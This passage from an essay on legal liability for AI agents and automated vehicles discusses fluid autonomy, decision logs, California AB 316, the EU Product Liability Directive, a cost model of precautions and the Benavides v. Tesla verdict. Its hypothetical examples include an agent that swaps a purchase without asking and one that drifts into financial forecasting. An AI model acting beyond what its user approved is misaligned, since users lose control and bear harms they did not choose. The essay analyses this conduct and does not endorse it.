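Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, raise the more basic objection that an agent may have no fixed level of autonomy. Its steps vary by chance, it adapts to earlier exchanges with its user, and the degree of human control can change while it works. The agent buying the heater might work at several levels within a few minutes, as it asks about the budget, searches alone, asks for a card number, and then replaces a sold-out model without asking.

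Mukherjee and Chang argue that this undermines the user's control and the developer's ability to foresee harm, on which liability usually depends. They imagine a contract-drafting agent that gradually starts producing financial forecasts for its user. When a forecast contains a serious error, the developer can argue that the agent was never meant for this work, and the user can reply that it had seemed able to do it. They conclude that courts will often be unable to separate the human's contribution from the machine's, and they prefer rules that do not require this separation, such as strict liability or no-fault compensation.

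One reply is that liability could follow the agent's mode at the time of the harm, as shown by its logs. British law already uses vehicle data this way. Interface recommends recording agents' decisions and when control passes between agent and user. In the heater case, a log could show whether the agent asked about the replacement, what it displayed and what the man clicked.

This largely answers the objection that autonomy varies, but the rule needs adjusting. The fire might start months after the purchase, so the agent's mode when it made the decision matters more than its mode when the harm occurred. An agent may also decide for itself when to consult its user, and Feng and colleagues list reliably identifying which actions need approval as an open problem. Even if a log shows that the agent acted alone, a court must still decide whether it should have asked the user first.

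The injured person also needs access to the logs. All ten applications in the AutoGen trial kept logs or offered something better, but Cihon and colleagues warn that developers of closed-source systems may not share their logs with users. The heater's user could then depend on the developer for evidence, much as a British user-in-charge may depend on the company behind the car.

Even good logs may not show how much of an agent's choice came from months of adapting to its user. This is a serious problem in copyright law, which Mukherjee and Chang also discuss, because ownership depends on who created what. It matters less in negligence, where a court can ask whether the user and the developer each took reasonable care, and hold both liable, without dividing the agent's behaviour between them. A later version of Mukherjee and Chang's argument, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), applies their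 approach where the origin of a contribution remains unclear after "reasonable provenance practices", so better records would leave fewer cases for it to cover.

A court with such records, however, would have little need for an autonomy level, because it could look directly at what the user saw and could have stopped. Levels would be more useful before anything goes wrong, for example to an insurer setting a premium or a developer deciding where to add an approval step.

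### Robots and other embodied AI

Agents with bodies can injure people directly. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) examine systems that learn and act in the physical world, such as delivery robots and robots that care for elderly people. They ask who is to blame if a highly autonomous surgical robot removes a healthy organ. They consider existing rules for industrial robots and automated vehicles insufficient, and call for mandatory testing and certification, and clearer liability rules.

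Lawmakers could copy Britain's authorised self-driving entity and require a named company to answer for each robot. A regulator would then know which company to order to fix a fault, without first working out the robot's level of autonomy. Victims would still need a separate route to compensation, as they do in Britain.

Deciding what the company was vouching for would be harder. British authorisation covers one activity, driving, in specified places and circumstances. A household robot might cook, clean and help someone out of bed, and it might learn new tasks after it is sold. Perlo and colleagues point out that such continuous learning is a challenge for existing safety-testing methods.

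## Should autonomy decide who pays? Objections and evidence

Courts could decide who pays for the harm an AI agent does without grading its autonomy. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, would divide liability according to how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy the damage. A court would look at who had the results of safety tests, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the money and technical skill to act.

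Kolt avoids a test of blame because everyone involved could then point to the agent's independence. He repeats another legal scholar's warning about the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. Under that law, a person with less control over their agent is less likely to be liable for the agent's actions. If courts applied that rule to software, operators could escape liability by not controlling it. Kolt also doubts that liability for AI agents should be limited to foreseeable harm, since their behaviour is hard to predict.

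Kolt's two criteria, ability to prevent the accident and ability to pay, can point to different parties. A small firm that adapted an agent may have been best placed to prevent an accident, while the company that trained the underlying model has the money. Kolt gives no rule for weighing them. Ability to pay matters a great deal to the victim, but compulsory insurance could secure payment without charging a rich company for somebody else's mistake.

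Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, distinguishes victims who chose to rely on an AI from those who did not. A client who replaces their lawyer with an AI tool has chosen to rely on it, and can check its advice or stop using it. Herbosch thinks the client should bear some of the loss if they were careless, because that encourages care. A cyclist hit by a partly automated car made no such choice, and making them bear the loss would not prevent any harm. He thinks the cyclist should have a claim against both the developer and the "deployer", his term for anyone who puts an agent to work, including a driver.

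Herbosch favours strict liability for developers of highly complex systems, reduced where the deployer was careless. Without strict liability, fully informed buyers might still push developers to improve their products, but a developer that cannot predict its own system cannot fully inform anyone. He is less consistent about deployers. He first describes strict liability as necessary for them too, then rejects it as too inflexible and would judge their decision to rely on the agent by what they knew. The second position fits his argument better. It also departs from the sliding scale, because a well-informed user of a very autonomous agent could have a heavy duty of care.

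### Two laws that do not use levels

In California, people who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bill AB 316 added this rule to state law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. If the man whose agent bought his neighbour a recalled heater lived in California, he could no longer plead that the agent had acted alone, but he could argue that he had no reason to expect an unsafe purchase and that the developer was more at fault. The agent's autonomy would support both arguments. Because autonomy can still be used as evidence, a California court could use something like Interface's scale to compare the parties' fault.

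AB 316 probably changes little in practice, and victims still have to prove their case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, found no case in which the defence had succeeded. Its example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay a misinformed passenger $812.02. Two business groups feared that the bill would keep out relevant evidence about AI systems. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available (California Legislature, 2025).

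Under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, compensation depends on whether a product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

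The new directive addresses some of the problems that the Law Commissions saw in Britain's product liability law. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own update introduced, or that a safety update would have fixed. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. Autonomy still matters somewhat, because courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. But the test is the same whether an agent asks before every click or never asks. The directive also does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help someone whose agent spent their savings on the wrong shares.

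### Precautions before the agent acts

Interface, Kolt and Herbosch all want liability to make people careful. They disagree about whether someone who gives up control of a task also gives up the power to prevent harm. The difference between control and the power to prevent harm is easier to see with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose the heater-buying agent's purchases cause an expected harm of 100 to people like the neighbour if nobody takes precautions. The user can read the seller's page, which takes time worth 5 and removes 30 of the harm. The developer can build in a search for recalls, which costs 20 and removes 50. The two precautions catch different faults, so together they remove 80.

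| Precautions | Remaining harm | Cost of precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| User's check only | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Developer's safeguard only | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Both | 20 | 25 | 45 |

Taking both precautions costs the least overall. If the developer pays a share *s* of any harm and the user pays the rest, the safeguard saves the developer 50*s*, which is more than its cost of 20 when *s* is above 40%. The check saves the user 30(1 − *s*), which is more than its cost of 5 when *s* is below about 83%. Any share between those limits makes both precautions worth taking. The total cost rises to 70 if the developer pays for all the harm, because the user then has no reason to check, and to 75 if the user pays for all of it, because the developer then leaves out the safeguard.

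A more autonomous agent buys without asking, and the user can only skim a list of recent orders. Skimming still costs 5 but reduces the harm by only 4. Adding it to the safeguard would raise the total cost from 70 to 71, so it isn't worth doing. Making the developer pay for all the harm therefore doesn't discourage any useful precaution by the user.

This is a good argument for moving liability as autonomy rises, but it doesn't justify the full scale, because greater autonomy removes a reason to charge the user without adding a reason to charge the developer more. A developer's share of 50% would work equally well here, since the developer would still install the safeguard and the user would still not check.

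The result also depends on which precautions the calculation includes. Before handing over the job, the user might spend 5 to restrict the agent to shops that screen out recalled goods, which might reduce the harm by 30. The developer's share should then again be between 40% and 83%, even though the user has no control at the moment of purchase. Interface's scale can allow for this because it keeps users responsible for choosing and setting up their agents, but a rule based only on control during the act could not.

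The model leaves out prices and contracts. A developer that pays more compensation will probably charge more for its agent, and may use its terms of service to pass the cost back to users. In theory, developers and users could agree on the cheapest precautions whatever the law was, but Herbosch doubts this for systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. The model also leaves out negligence rules. If the law required both precautions and made a careless party pay, each side would take its own precaution to avoid liability, and no fixed split of compensation would be needed. The neighbour would then bear the remaining harm of 20.

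### Benavides v. Tesla

Liability is harder to assign at the middle levels of autonomy, because the user keeps formal control but may not be able to use it well. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided fault in such a case. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's limit of 45 miles an hour and took the car to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

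Autopilot was a level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road, and he admitted that he knew this. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) lists as undisputed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

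Tesla's best opportunities to prevent the crash came earlier. Its manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a rural two-lane road. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict him. After a fatal crash in 2016, federal investigators had advised carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers' attention better. Tesla did not respond to their report. On the night of McGee's crash, the car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake.

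The civil jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jury set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of this is about $43 million. The jury also awarded the claimants $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish Tesla. These make up more than four-fifths of Tesla's total of about $243 million.

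Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury accepted the two main criticisms of the design, that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and that it had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla argued in a post-trial motion that the car was not defective and that McGee alone caused the injuries.

Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla then appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Business groups also filed a brief supporting Tesla,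 and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

The verdict is weak evidence that Autopilot made McGee careless. The claimants' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in any car, and drivers without Autopilot run the same stop sign. One expert had no empirical study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people, although 47 of the 675 drivers in a German survey for Tesla thought the car could drive itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Its findings are stronger evidence than the verdict because they cover a series of crashes.

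The case is better evidence against basing liability on the level of autonomy. McGee had the last chance to prevent the crash, but Tesla had several earlier ones, which the "level 2" label does not reflect. The division of fault also matters to victims, who in this case had not chosen to rely on Autopilot. The jury assigned McGee a share worth about $86 million, far more than most motorists could pay. Under the new EU directive, a driver's carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective car owed a bystander.

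### Taking back control

A level 3 user, unlike McGee, is allowed to look away from the road, so the law has to decide how quickly that person should be able to resume driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator. The automated car prompted them to take over in non-urgent situations, in some runs while they were reading. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and their times were longer and more variable when they had been reading.

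The longest times may overstate the difficulty, because nobody had a reason to hurry. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found that people responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a device or looking at something else. But a short takeover time does not prove that the person was ready to drive, because people can take the wheel before they understand the traffic. The spread in takeover times matters more for liability than the average, because a takeover period based on the average driver would be too short for many people who were doing what the law allowed.

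In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), the lawyer William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman proposed rules for driving shared between a human and a computer. The rules would treat the computer as a driver that owes other road users a duty of care, and hold the manufacturer liable for the computer's negligence. They would also protect the human from blame for a period after a request to take over. Britain's transition period gives users similar protection, but only from prosecution. Widen and Koopman's rules would also protect them in civil claims, which might save an inattentive but law-abiding user from paying for a crash they had no time to prevent.

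### Labels and empty approvals

There is little evidence that developers would label their systems at a lower level to keep liability with users. Interface's levels have no legal force, so developers of AI agents gain nothing yet by understating them.

If the official level decided who was liable, a company could also advertise a high level of autonomy while bearing only the liability that comes with a low one. Tesla's Autopilot was officially level 2, which left the driver in charge, but Tesla said in a commercial that the person in the driving seat "is only there for legal reasons". Autopilot did need supervision, so this does not show that Tesla chose level 2 to avoid liability. There is also no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, and Hanson Bridgett reports that the court rebuked the claimants' lawyers for taking statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, out of context.

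The case also includes something close to an empty approval step. Autopilot checked for attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, so a driver could pass the check without looking at the road, much as the user of an agent can click "approve" without reading. Tesla argued that criticism of this check was irrelevant because McGee had his hands on the wheel. The claimants replied that this was the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida agreed that the jury should hear about it.

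A court could deal with both tactics by ignoring the label and looking at what an ordinary person in the user's position could have noticed and stopped. The test has to cover earlier choices too. A user who tells an agent never to ask permission has no control when it makes a purchase, and a court that looked only at that moment would reward the user for giving up control. Kolt warns about this incentive, and here the user is the one who benefits. The court should also ask whether it was reasonable to hand over control.

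Actual control is harder to predict than a published level, so basing liability on it makes it harder for insurers to set premiums and for users to know their duties. Judges and juries also know the outcome, so a warning that the user missed may look more obvious to them than it was. As a compromise, an independently certified level could create a presumption about who was in control, which either side could rebut with the agent's logs. This would help insurers set premiums, though the most contested cases would still depend on the logs.
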